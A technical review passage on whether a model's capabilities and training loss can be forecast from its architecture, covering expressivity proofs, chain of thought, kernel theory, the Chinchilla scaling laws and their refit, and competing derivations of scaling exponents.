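An earlier proof implied that a restricted version of Gated DeltaNet could not tell odd from even, but the model succeeded on tasks of that kind in the experiments. The proof had assumed exact arithmetic, and the rounding that real computers do makes the task possible. How well a proof about an architecture predicts capability therefore depends on how accurately it describes the machine that runs it.

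### How intermediate steps remove the limit

A reasoning model writes a "chain of thought" before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes in sequence. The model can then track the cups easily by writing down their order after each instruction, because each new order takes only one more rearrangement to work out. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses this scheme for permutations of five objects. It also proves that a transformer with T written steps can simulate any circuit of size T.

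In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much more a transformer can compute with different numbers of chain-of-thought steps. The negative results in the table all assume that certain complexity classes differ.

| Steps allowed for an input of n tokens | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot track five cups through lists of every length |
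| About log n | About 10 | Still cannot always tell whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| About n | About 1,000 | Can track anything with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| About n² | About 1 million | Can tell whether the route exists |
| Any fixed power of n | No single figure | Can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

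To prove the positive results, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one move of the machine. The tape does not fit inside the network, so the transformer adds up the past moves to find the machine's current position, looks back to the last time the machine was there, and reads off the symbol the machine wrote then. The construction uses a somewhat idealised form of attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that a transformer with the form of attention used in real models can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is not capped.

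A transformer can also take the extra steps without writing text, by running its input through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) shows that such a "looped" transformer can do any deterministic computation that a written chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that replacing any trained transformer's chain of thought with filler text or a copy of the question reduces its accuracy to what a fixed-depth circuit could reach. For multiplying even permutations of five objects, of which there are 60, that accuracy is no better than guessing, again assuming that TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ. In their experiments, small transformers, most with four layers, multiplied lists of 8 to 128 permutations perfectly while writing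 the running product, but fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Networks trained without a chain of thought managed only short lists, although deeper networks managed longer ones.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, which lowered the models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker support for the theory, because nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on those problems. A model that has learned to rely on its chain of thought might also do badly without it, even on a problem that could be solved in one pass.

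These results mean that a system can exceed a limit proved for its network. The limit applies to a model that has to answer immediately, but not to one with the same weights that can write before answering. A model that can run code could also pass the list of instructions to a ten-line program. To apply the proofs, a forecaster would need to know how people will run the system, which is not part of the architecture and can change after training.

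### Learning from arbitrary data

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out using a system's design to forecast how well it will learn. Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible inputs, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of five inputs and guesses the other three. There are eight ways to label those three. Whatever the learner guesses, one labeling matches all three guesses, three match two, three match one, and one matches none. Averaged over the eight labelings, half of the guesses are right. This is true of a transformer, a coin toss, and an algorithm that always predicts the opposite of the pattern in its data.

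The calculation gives every labeling the same weight, and the standard reply is that real data are not equally likely to take every possible form. Almost all the ways of sorting a million photographs into two piles are random, and nobody would want a system to learn them. Simon and colleagues list regularities that real data share. Many images and sounds have similar mixtures of coarse and fine structure, word frequencies follow nearly the same curve in many languages, and both texts and images contain large structures made of smaller ones. They conclude that deep learning must depend on features like these, which are shared by all the kinds of data on which it succeeds.

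The theorems therefore rule out a general ranking of architectures as learners, but not a forecast that takes the data into account. Leike and Hutter similarly found that no agent outranks another until someone assigns weights to the environments. Anyone predicting which of two designs will learn better has to describe the data, which is the hardest part of the recipe to specify.

### Rice's theorem and finite networks

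Rice's theorem looks like an even more general obstacle. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that if some programs' outputs have a property and others' don't, no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether its output has that property. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever print "yes". Someone could take any program, remove its print statements, and make it print "yes" when it finishes. The checker could then be used to tell whether the original program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had already proved no procedure can do for all programs.

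Rice's theorem excludes a single procedure that can tell, for every program, whether its output has a property such as containing working malware. That leaves room for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because the theorem covers programs that may run forever, while one pass through a trained network always ends after a known number of operations. The network also accepts a finite number of inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for a million of them, there are 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> inputs of full length, and a procedure could in principle try each one. A training run of fixed length is a finite computation too. Real systems have to stop, but the theorem does apply to an idealised model that can write forever, because such a model can simulate any Turing machine.

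In practice, nobody can test a network on 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> inputs. Other methods can prove that a network meets a stated constraint without trying every input, but Nguyen describes them as difficult to scale to modern architectures. Forecasters seldom need that much certainty. A prediction that a model will solve between 65 and 75 percent of a benchmark is about an average, so it can be correct even if nobody can prove what the model does on every input.

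### Calculating test error in advance

In one setting, theorists can calculate a network's test error, its average error on new examples, before they train it. The network has to be extremely wide, and its random starting weights have to be smaller the wider it is, in proportion to one over the square root of the width. Each weight then barely moves during training, but there are so many weights that the output still changes a great deal. Because the weights stay close to their starting values, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

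f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ<sub>0</sub>) + ∇f(x; θ<sub>0</sub>) · (θ − θ<sub>0</sub>).

Here θ (theta) stands for all the weights, θ<sub>0</sub> for their starting values, and ∇f for how strongly the output for input x responds to a change in each weight. If training minimises squared error in small steps, the result is the same as that of an older statistical method, kernel regression. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ<sub>0</sub>) · ∇f(x′; θ<sub>0</sub>).

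The neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input, x′, changes the network's output for another, x. The architecture determines the kernel, which determines how the network generalises from its examples.

To calculate the error, theorists split the target function, which gives the correct output for every input, into a set of basic patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue λ<sub>i</sub> (lambda), which measures how readily the network learns it, and the full list of eigenvalues is the kernel's spectrum. If the network trains on n examples without noise until it fits them exactly, it learns a fraction

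L<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub> ÷ (λ<sub>i</sub> + κ)

of pattern i, where κ (kappa) is whatever number makes the fractions add up to n. If v<sub>i</sub> is the amount of pattern i in the target, the expected squared error on new examples is approximately

Σ (1 − L<sub>i</sub>)² v<sub>i</sub>² ÷ (1 − Σ L<sub>i</sub>² ÷ n).

Suppose ten patterns have an eigenvalue of 1, a thousand have an eigenvalue of 0.01, and there are 100 training examples. Then κ is 0.1, and the network learns 91 percent of each strong pattern and 9 percent of each weak one. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the predicted error is about 0.01 if the target contains only strong patterns and 0.99 if it contains only weak ones. The architecture, the inputs and the number of examples are the same in both cases.

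Besides the architecture and the number of examples, the calculation therefore requires the spectrum, which depends on the inputs as well as the architecture, and the target function. In practice, researchers have to estimate the target function from labelled examples, since anyone who knew it completely would have no reason to train a network. Simon and colleagues report that the predictions of test performance are accurate when both are given. This method forecasts performance from the full recipe, without trial runs.

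Most successful networks fall outside the kernel setting because they learn features. Training changes how their inner layers represent the input. For example, some units come to respond to edges in a picture. In the kernel setting, the inner representations stay almost exactly as the random starting weights made them. If they change during training, the kernel changes too, in a way that depends on the data, so there is no fixed spectrum to put into the formula.

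Rescaling a network's output can be enough to move it from one setting to the other. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied the larger network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved, even though its error fell. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. Networks that learn features this way often need far fewer examples than the kernel calculation predicts. But there is some evidence that language models stay close to the kernel setting when developers fine-tune them.

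Theorists have also solved some cases in which networks learn features, but only under strong assumptions, such as inputs drawn from a bell curve and a target that depends on only a few combinations of those inputs. No general theory connects these cases.

### The case that a predictive theory is coming

Simon and colleagues think such a theory is on its way. They call it "learning mechanics" and expect it to resemble physics, where the ideal gas law assumes infinitely many particles and still describes a real container of gas. Their evidence includes solvable cases, infinitely wide networks, and simple empirical regularities such as scaling laws.

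Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The best rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error for a very large model would be too expensive. Theorists studied infinitely wide networks that do learn features and worked out how to rescale a network so that the best rate stays nearly constant as width increases. Developers can then tune the rate on a small model and use it for a large one. Nguyen also counts this among the few predictions in the field that extrapolate well. Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully explain why the method works at realistic widths. The theory predicts a good setting for training, which is much easier than predicting what the trained model will be able to do.

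Simon and colleagues also point to similarities between systems with different designs. Two image generators, one a transformer and the other built on an older architecture, produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Language models and vision models represent their inputs in increasingly similar ways as they improve, although researchers recently found that this result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Simon and colleagues find these similarities encouraging because behaviour common to many systems should have a simple explanation. They are less encouraging for forecasting from architecture alone, because if different architectures learn nearly the same thing, most of the information about what they learn must be in the data.

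Sceptics object that competent people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that the most revealing systems are recent, that many more researchers now work on the problem, and that other sciences also took decades to develop. This is a fair answer to the claim that a theory is impossible, but it is little evidence that one is near. They largely agree with critics that solvable models are primitive next to a large language model, and for now they hope for useful theories of the parts. They also agree that the field needs a theory of data, and want a theory of learning to go with it. Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that people working with AI will make the breakthroughs, and add that people will need a theory they can understand in order to oversee AI systems.

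The most important objection for forecasting is that a theory of weights and training steps is too fine-grained to capture a model's high-level behaviour, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues answer that deep learning needs study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. They place their own theory, learning mechanics, at the level of physics and a model's capabilities at the level of psychology, the farthest from physics. Even if learning mechanics achieves what they intend, somebody will still have to connect its averages to what a model can do.

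## How training loss falls with scale, as measured and as derived from theory

Developers can forecast a large language model's training loss from trial runs because loss falls in a regular way as models grow. Theorists have proposed several explanations, including two from 2026 that differ on whether the text or the network determines how fast the loss falls.

### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When a model had ample data and training, its loss depended on its number of parameters, N, roughly as

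L = (N<sub>c</sub> ÷ N)<sup>0.076</sup>,

where N<sub>c</sub> is a constant. In a power law like this one, doubling N always multiplies the loss by the same factor, here 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times as much compute therefore cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

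Kaplan and colleagues also varied the shape of their transformers while holding the number of parameters fixed, and found that shape had little effect on the loss. A network with 6 layers, each 4,288 units wide, came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers, each 1,600 units wide. Only networks with fewer than two layers or very extreme proportions departed clearly from the trend. Predicting the loss from size still requires the constant N<sub>c</sub>, which they had to measure on trained models. Its value depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is tokenized, and they attach no fundamental meaning to it.

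A pure power law cannot hold forever, because it falls towards zero and no model can predict every next word. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that their curves would have to flatten. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor:

L = E + A ÷ N<sup>a</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>b</sup>.

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is that from finite data. The exponents a and b set how fast these terms shrink, and the coefficients A and B set how large they are. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

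They then trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. For a model of that size the formula gives

1.69 + 406.4 ÷ (70 billion)<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7 ÷ (1.4 trillion)<sup>0.28</sup> ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

A loss of 1.94 is what a model would get if it gave the correct token a probability of about 14 percent every time.

Developers mostly use such formulas to decide how to divide compute between model size and training data. For ten times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.4 times as large and using 1.9 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They differed partly because Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that store the vocabulary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Hoffmann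 and colleagues' recommendation held up under various changes to the analysis.

### A mistake in the Chinchilla constants

The recommendation held up better than the formula's constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The published formula fitted these points badly.

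They traced this to two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13 percent for a typical dataset. They had also averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the value being minimized so small that the fitting program stopped too early. The averaging also made the margin of error implausibly narrow. A margin that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. A lead Chinchilla author confirmed the explanation.

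The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. For a model of Chinchilla's size, they change the total predicted loss only slightly but split it very differently among the formula's terms.

| Constants | Floor | Finite model | Finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Published fit before rounding | 1.69 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
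| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The difference matters more for larger models. With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, the published constants give a loss of about 1.81, slightly below the lowest loss the refit allows for any model. The published constants also imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla.

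Even the refit leaves some constants poorly determined. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 1,293 for B, more than half its estimated value, although the standard error of each exponent is only 0.02. Many combinations of exponent and coefficient produce nearly the same curve within the range of the data and differ noticeably only beyond it.

### Predicting GPT-4's loss

OpenAI used a simpler curve to predict the final loss of GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers trained small models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted

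L = aC<sup>b</sup> + c,

where C is compute, c is the floor and b is negative. They made the prediction shortly after the large run started and used none of its partial results. It closely matched GPT-4's final loss, which they measured on OpenAI's own code, none of it in the training data.

OpenAI based this forecast on trial runs. It obtained a, b and c by training models and measuring them, and nobody could have found these numbers by examining GPT-4's architecture. The method had to stay the same at every size, and OpenAI says it built its training infrastructure specifically to behave predictably across scales. The report also forecasts success on some programming tasks, which cannot be predicted from loss alone.

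Other extrapolations have been less accurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in Hoffmann and colleagues' data and used it to predict the loss of runs with up to 50 times as much compute. The formula fits the whole dataset well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

*Skaling* (2026) found a similar pattern in Farseer, a separately developed family of about 400 training runs. The Chinchilla formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A modified formula, in which the effects of model size and data interact, reduced the error for larger models by two-thirds but made almost no difference for the most distant predictions. OpenAI's predictions were probably more accurate partly because its curve had only one input, compute. The Chinchilla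 formula has to separate the effect of size from the effect of data, and small errors in that separation grow as predictions move further from the fitted range.

A theory that supplied the exponents would help with these long extrapolations. If a developer used 10,000 times as much data, the data term would shrink to 7.6 percent of its original size with an exponent of 0.28, and to 3.3 percent with an exponent of 0.37.

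### Deriving the exponent from the text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two properties of the text. The calculation applies to models that are large enough and trained for long enough that only the amount of text limits their performance.

The first property is how much seeing more of the preceding text improves prediction. A reader can predict the next word much better from the last ten words than from "the" alone. The remaining uncertainty, averaged over the text, is the lowest loss any predictor could reach with that much context. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the gap between this loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to n<sup>−γ</sup>, where n is the number of preceding tokens and γ (gamma) is a constant. In TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written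 by language models, γ is 0.325, so doubling the context removes about 20 percent of the uncertainty that more context could remove.

The second property is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, the researchers compared how often the two occur n places apart with how often they would by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table falls roughly in proportion to n<sup>−β</sup>. For TinyStories, β is 0.88, so doubling the distance nearly halves the strength.

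Combining these gives the exponent in three steps:

1. A model learns from a limited sample of P tokens, so chance affects how often each pair appears in it. As in an opinion poll, the random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√P.
2. The model can use a token n places back only if the connection is stronger than this random error. Setting n<sup>−β</sup> equal to P<sup>−1/2</sup> gives n = P<sup>1/(2β)</sup>, which is how far back the model can usefully look. For TinyStories, ten times as much text extends this horizon by a factor of 3.7.
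3. The loss above the floor falls as the horizon to the power −γ. Substituting the horizon from the second step makes it fall as P<sup>−γ/(2β)</sup>.

For TinyStories, the exponent is 0.325 ÷ (2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185. The researchers made the same calculation for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on increasing amounts of text from each dataset.

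| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, from the value of extra context | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, from the fading of connections | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent, γ ÷ (2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent in trained models (95% interval) | 0.163 to 0.181, using ten dataset sizes | 0.147 to 0.161, using eight dataset sizes |
| Predicted share of the excess loss left after using ten times the data | 65% | 72% |

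The measured ranges overlap with the predictions for both texts. The theory also passed a more detailed test. Cagnetta and colleagues plotted the loss separately for tokens with different amounts of preceding text. The curves were quite different, but they lay almost on top of one another when rescaled using γ and β. Other values of β gave a worse match, except for a LLaMA-style model, where about 0.65 worked better than 0.88.

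The derivation's one assumption about the network is that it quickly learns to use a connection once that connection stands out from the random error, so that most of the remaining loss comes from the network's limited horizon. In TinyStories, predictions from up to 12 preceding tokens did improve faster than the loss as a whole. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for the kernel methods that theorists can already solve. The architecture therefore has to belong to the broad class for which the assumption holds, and within that class the text determines the exponent.

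Finding γ still requires training some models, because there are far too many possible ten-token contexts to count. Cagnetta and colleagues instead estimated the uncertainty from the losses of trained models. Different types of transformer, a non-transformer network called Mamba and a program that looks up matching passages gave similar results, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text. But the main estimate came from the model trained on the most text, whose losses are among those the theory explains. In principle, one good model could replace a series of trial runs in finding the exponent, but the researchers have not yet used the method to predict the loss of a much larger run in advance.

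The largest datasets in these experiments allowed a useful horizon of only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. In WikiText, the connection between tokens fades at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might change once a model can look further back. If the TinyStories exponents continued to hold, extending the horizon from 30 to 100,000 tokens would take about 1.6 million times as much text. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the long documents that current models can read.

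### Deriving the exponents from the network

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of language models fix the exponents, while the details of the text and the architecture change only the coefficients. They combine three earlier studies into the formula

L = c<sub>τ</sub> ÷ τ<sup>1/3</sup> + c<sub>m</sub> ÷ m + c<sub>ℓ</sub> ÷ ℓ + L<sub>0</sub>.

Here m is the network's width, ℓ is its number of layers, L<sub>0</sub> is the loss floor, and τ is training time, measured as the number of training steps weighted by step size. A different mechanism produces each of the first three terms.

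The exponent of one third for training time comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. To become more confident about the next token, a network has to spread its scores further apart. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the avoidable loss falls roughly as 1/s, where s is the spread of the scores, while the rate at which training widens the spread falls as 1/s². The spread therefore grows as the cube root of training time τ, and the avoidable loss falls as τ<sup>−1/3</sup>. Halving the avoidable loss requires doubling the spread, which takes eight times as much training.

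This holds only in the middle of the process, when the network's predictions are fairly confident but still much less confident than they should be. Liu and colleagues tested it on Pythia, a family of public models with copies saved at many stages of training. After an early phase that behaved differently, the loss fell with an exponent close to one third in models of various sizes. The late-training results fit the derivation less well, because the spread of the scores stopped growing while the loss kept falling at the same rate. The researchers attribute this to changes in the direction of the weights, which had a similar effect in a simplified network, but they have not derived the exponent for that case.

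In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that loss falls as language models get wider because their internal representations overlap less. A model represents each token or concept as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the model's width. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, and a model with a few thousand dimensions has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, so the directions overlap, which is called superposition. If the directions spread out as evenly as possible, the squared overlap between any two is about 1/m. In their account, this part of the loss is proportional to the squared overlap, so it halves when the width doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. They measured an exponent of 0.91 in four families of public models, close to that prediction.

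Their small-scale experiments also show when the text would affect the width exponent. If a network represents only the common features, the exponent depends on how quickly feature frequencies fall off. Even with strong superposition, a very uneven distribution of frequencies can raise the exponent above 1, but token frequencies in ordinary language are not that uneven. The width exponent is therefore insensitive to the text within wide limits.

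*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) proposes that loss falls with depth because most layers attempt much the same correction, and averaging them reduces their individual errors. Averaging ℓ independent errors makes the typical error smaller by a factor of √ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of the error, so it falls as 1/ℓ, an exponent of 1. In a mid-sized Pythia model, the middle layers changed the representations of 99.6 percent of tokens by small and similar amounts. Successive changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which would be surprising if the layers were following a smooth path towards the answer. A smooth path would also give an exponent of 3, whereas the researchers measured 1.2 ± 0.3 in the Chinchilla data.

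They cannot exclude other mechanisms, and they do not explain why the layers end up so similar. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) addresses that question. It also notes that in models with a simplified, linear form of attention, theorists had linked the depth exponent to the statistics of the data.

### How well the fixed exponents fit

Liu and Gore fitted their formula to three families of models, then let the exponents vary to see whether the best-fitting values would be close to the theoretical ones.

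| Family | Time or data (theory: 0.33) | Width (theory: 1) | Depth (theory: 1) | Total parameters (theory: 0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.31 to 0.37 | Held at 1 | Held at 1 | Not fitted |
| Chinchilla | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | Held at 0.33 |
| Farseer | 0.349 ± 0.009 | Not separable from depth | Not separable from width | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

The exponent for total parameters follows from the exponents for width and depth. A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of N. Similarly, if a developer divides compute evenly between a larger model and more data, the loss above the floor should fall with an exponent of one sixth in compute.

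Most of the difference between the exponent of one sixth and Kaplan and colleagues' 0.050 for compute comes from the floor, which their law does not include. Suppose the loss is 2.8, of which 1.8 is the floor. Ten times as much compute reduces the other 1.0 to 0.68, so the total falls to 2.48, an 11 percent drop. Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts the same drop. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds that nearly all published studies report an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit no floor. The two formulas differ more over larger increases in compute. After a millionfold increase, the formula with a floor gives a loss of 1.9, while Kaplan and colleagues' law gives 1.4.

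The fits support exponents near the predicted values, but they don't establish the exact fractions. Farseer's exponent for total parameters is about three standard errors below one third, and Chinchilla's width exponent is about two standard errors below 1. Liu and Gore expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained models, so they excluded 80 of the 404 Farseer runs as under-trained and dropped the two smallest of the eight Pythia models from the width and depth fit. That left six Pythia models from which to estimate a width coefficient, a depth coefficient and a floor.

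The formula partly explains why Kaplan and colleagues saw so little effect of shape. With the Chinchilla coefficients, the best network is about 64 times as wide as it is deep, and any ratio between 20 and 180 adds less than 5 percent to the loss above the floor. But Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer network was 715 times as wide as it was deep. With the same coefficients, the formula predicts that its loss would be about 0.29 higher than that of the 48-layer network, whereas the measured difference was at most 3 percent, or about 0.07. This is a sizeable error, although six layers may be too few for a formula meant for large networks, and the coefficients come from different text.

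### Where the theories conflict

Cagnetta and colleagues predict that loss falls with more training text at an exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, depending on the kind of text. Liu and Gore predict an exponent of 0.33 for every kind of text and expect only the coefficient to vary. With a thousand times as much data, 28 percent of the excess loss would remain according to Cagnetta and colleagues' value for TinyStories, and 10 percent according to Liu and Gore's.

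Liu and Gore suggest that each could be right about a different stage of training. Early on, while a model's predictions are vague, softmax has little effect on the rate of learning, and the statistics of the text determine the exponent. Later, once the predictions become confident, the one-third law applies.

The experiments also differed in how often they reused text. Cagnetta and colleagues trained their models on a fixed body of text, usually 8 to 20 times over, and chose the settings that gave the lowest loss on new text. The runs that Liu and Gore analysed generally used each piece of text only once, so more data also meant more training steps. Those runs therefore measure the combined value of more text and more training, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues measured the value of more text when training was not a limitation.

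The difference in regimes cannot fully reconcile the two laws. Reading a text once cannot produce a lower loss than the best way of training on it. But if both losses approach the same floor, the single-pass loss, which falls with an exponent of one third, must eventually drop below the best achievable loss, which falls with an exponent of 0.185. At least one of the laws must therefore eventually fail for any given text and network.

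Part of the gap may come from how the floor is treated. Liu and Gore subtract a floor before they measure an exponent, whereas Cagnetta and colleagues fit theirs to the loss itself. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, the floor is 1.5 and the rest falls with an exponent of one third. Ten times as much data brings the loss down to 2.20, which gives an exponent of about 0.14 if the floor is ignored. In the TinyStories experiments, the measured exponent also fell as the researchers included larger datasets, from about 0.186 with five dataset sizes to 0.162 with twelve. A floor would cause such a fall, but so would the models' limited context, the explanation Cagnetta and colleagues favour. Subtracting a floor would probably raise γ too, so it would change their prediction as well as their measurement.

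A good test would use artificial texts in which researchers can set γ and β separately, as Cagnetta and others have done. They would train the same network on several such texts until its predictions were confident, and subtract the floor the same way each time. If the exponent followed γ/(2β) from text to text, Liu and Gore would be wrong that their law is universal. If it stayed at one third, the text-based theory would apply only to an early stage.

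Repeating the training text is another way to test the two accounts. Liu and Gore think that once a dataset is large and varied enough, training on it again should keep lowering the loss, because the limit is then the number of training steps. In Cagnetta and colleagues' account, the amount of distinct text sets the horizon, so repetition cannot extend it. Their experiments don't show which account is right, because they tried only a limited range of repetitions and used far smaller datasets than those Liu and Gore have in mind.

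### Why the coefficients still have to be measured

Even if its exponents are right, neither theory predicts a value for the loss, because neither supplies the coefficients. Cagnetta and colleagues derive only proportionalities, without the constants. They expect many deep architectures to share an exponent for a given text, but the coefficients may differ substantially. Liu and Gore say that the coefficients depend on the text, the architecture, the learning rule and its settings, and that nobody yet knows how.

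Liu and Gore's formula for total parameters and data has the same exponents for the Chinchilla and Farseer families, but the loss it predicts also depends heavily on the coefficients and floor. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives a loss of 1.95 with Chinchilla's values and 1.70 with Farseer's. Most of the gap comes from the floors, which depend on the text and how it is split into tokens.

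A design change that halved the data coefficient would lower the loss as much as using eight times the data, because the data term falls only as the cube root of the amount of data. Liu and Gore cite Muon, a newer learning rule, as an example of such an improvement, since it speeds up training by a constant factor and leaves the exponent about the same. They expect most architecture changes to work this way. If so, a forecaster comparing two designs needs to know their coefficients, which the theory does not provide.

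Small errors in measuring these coefficients can also have large effects, because the ideal number of tokens per parameter depends on the cube of the ratio between the data and size coefficients. For the same Chinchilla runs, Liu and Gore's coefficients imply 36 tokens per parameter when they fit width and depth separately and about 24 when they fit total parameters, while Besiroglu and colleagues' refit implies about 20.

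Knowing both exponents would still make trial runs more useful, because it would reduce the unknowns in the Chinchilla formula from five to three. A developer could then estimate those three from fewer small models and extrapolate further with the same confidence. But a developer who fixed the data exponent at one third when the true value was 0.185 would greatly overestimate the benefit of a larger dataset, and might not discover the mistake from the small models.

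## Experiments that compare architectures and test predictions made before training

The theories of scaling do not give the coefficients that distinguish one architecture from another, so a developer who wants to know which of two designs is better usually has to train both. Researchers have made such comparisons with hundreds of thousands of small networks and far fewer language models. The results show how much architecture matters when the rest of the training setup stays the same. Researchers can also use them to check whether people could have picked the better design before training, by judgment or with a formula.

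### Ten architectures at several sizes

Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a transformer's shape had little effect on its loss. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, tested larger changes by training over 100 language models with ten different architectures and between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. Every model trained for 524,288 steps on the same web text, with the same vocabulary and learning rule. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on tests of language understanding.

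The table gives the loss on new text for five of the architectures. The ordinary transformer had 16 million parameters at the smallest size and 2.9 billion at the largest, and the others were roughly similar in size.

| Architecture | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 2.47 | 2.02 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| GLU-Transformer | 2.35 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.56 | 1.49 |
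| Evolved Transformer | 2.45 | 2.04 | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.55 |
| MLP-Mixer | – | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.73 | 1.61 |
| Performer | 2.88 | 2.44 | 2.23 | 2.16 | – |

The ranking of the architectures changed with model size. The Evolved Transformer, which was found by automated search, was slightly ahead of the ordinary transformer at the smallest size and clearly behind at the largest. The GLU-Transformer, which adds multiplicative gates to its layers, had a lead of 0.12 at the smallest size and none at the largest. A developer who had compared the Evolved Transformer with the ordinary one only at the smallest size would have picked the wrong one for a large model.

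Some differences were very large. Performer replaces attention with an approximation that needs less computation on long texts. With 739 million parameters, it had a higher loss than the ordinary transformer with 60 million, even though it used about nine times as much computation per pass.

Different coefficients alone would not produce this pattern. If two designs shared a floor and an exponent, the one with the higher loss would improve faster as it grew. Performer had the higher loss, but going from the base size to the large size lowered it by only 0.07, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary transformer. So Performer either had a smaller exponent or was approaching a higher floor. The fixed number of training steps could have created such a floor, because the loss that comes from too little training does not shrink as a model grows. Tay and colleagues fitted one straight line per architecture,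 which cannot separate the two explanations.

*Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) also reports scaling laws that have the same form across several kinds of network, but with exponents that depend on the details of the set-up. Liu and Gore expect a new architecture to change only the coefficients, but this may therefore hold only for designs close to the standard transformer.

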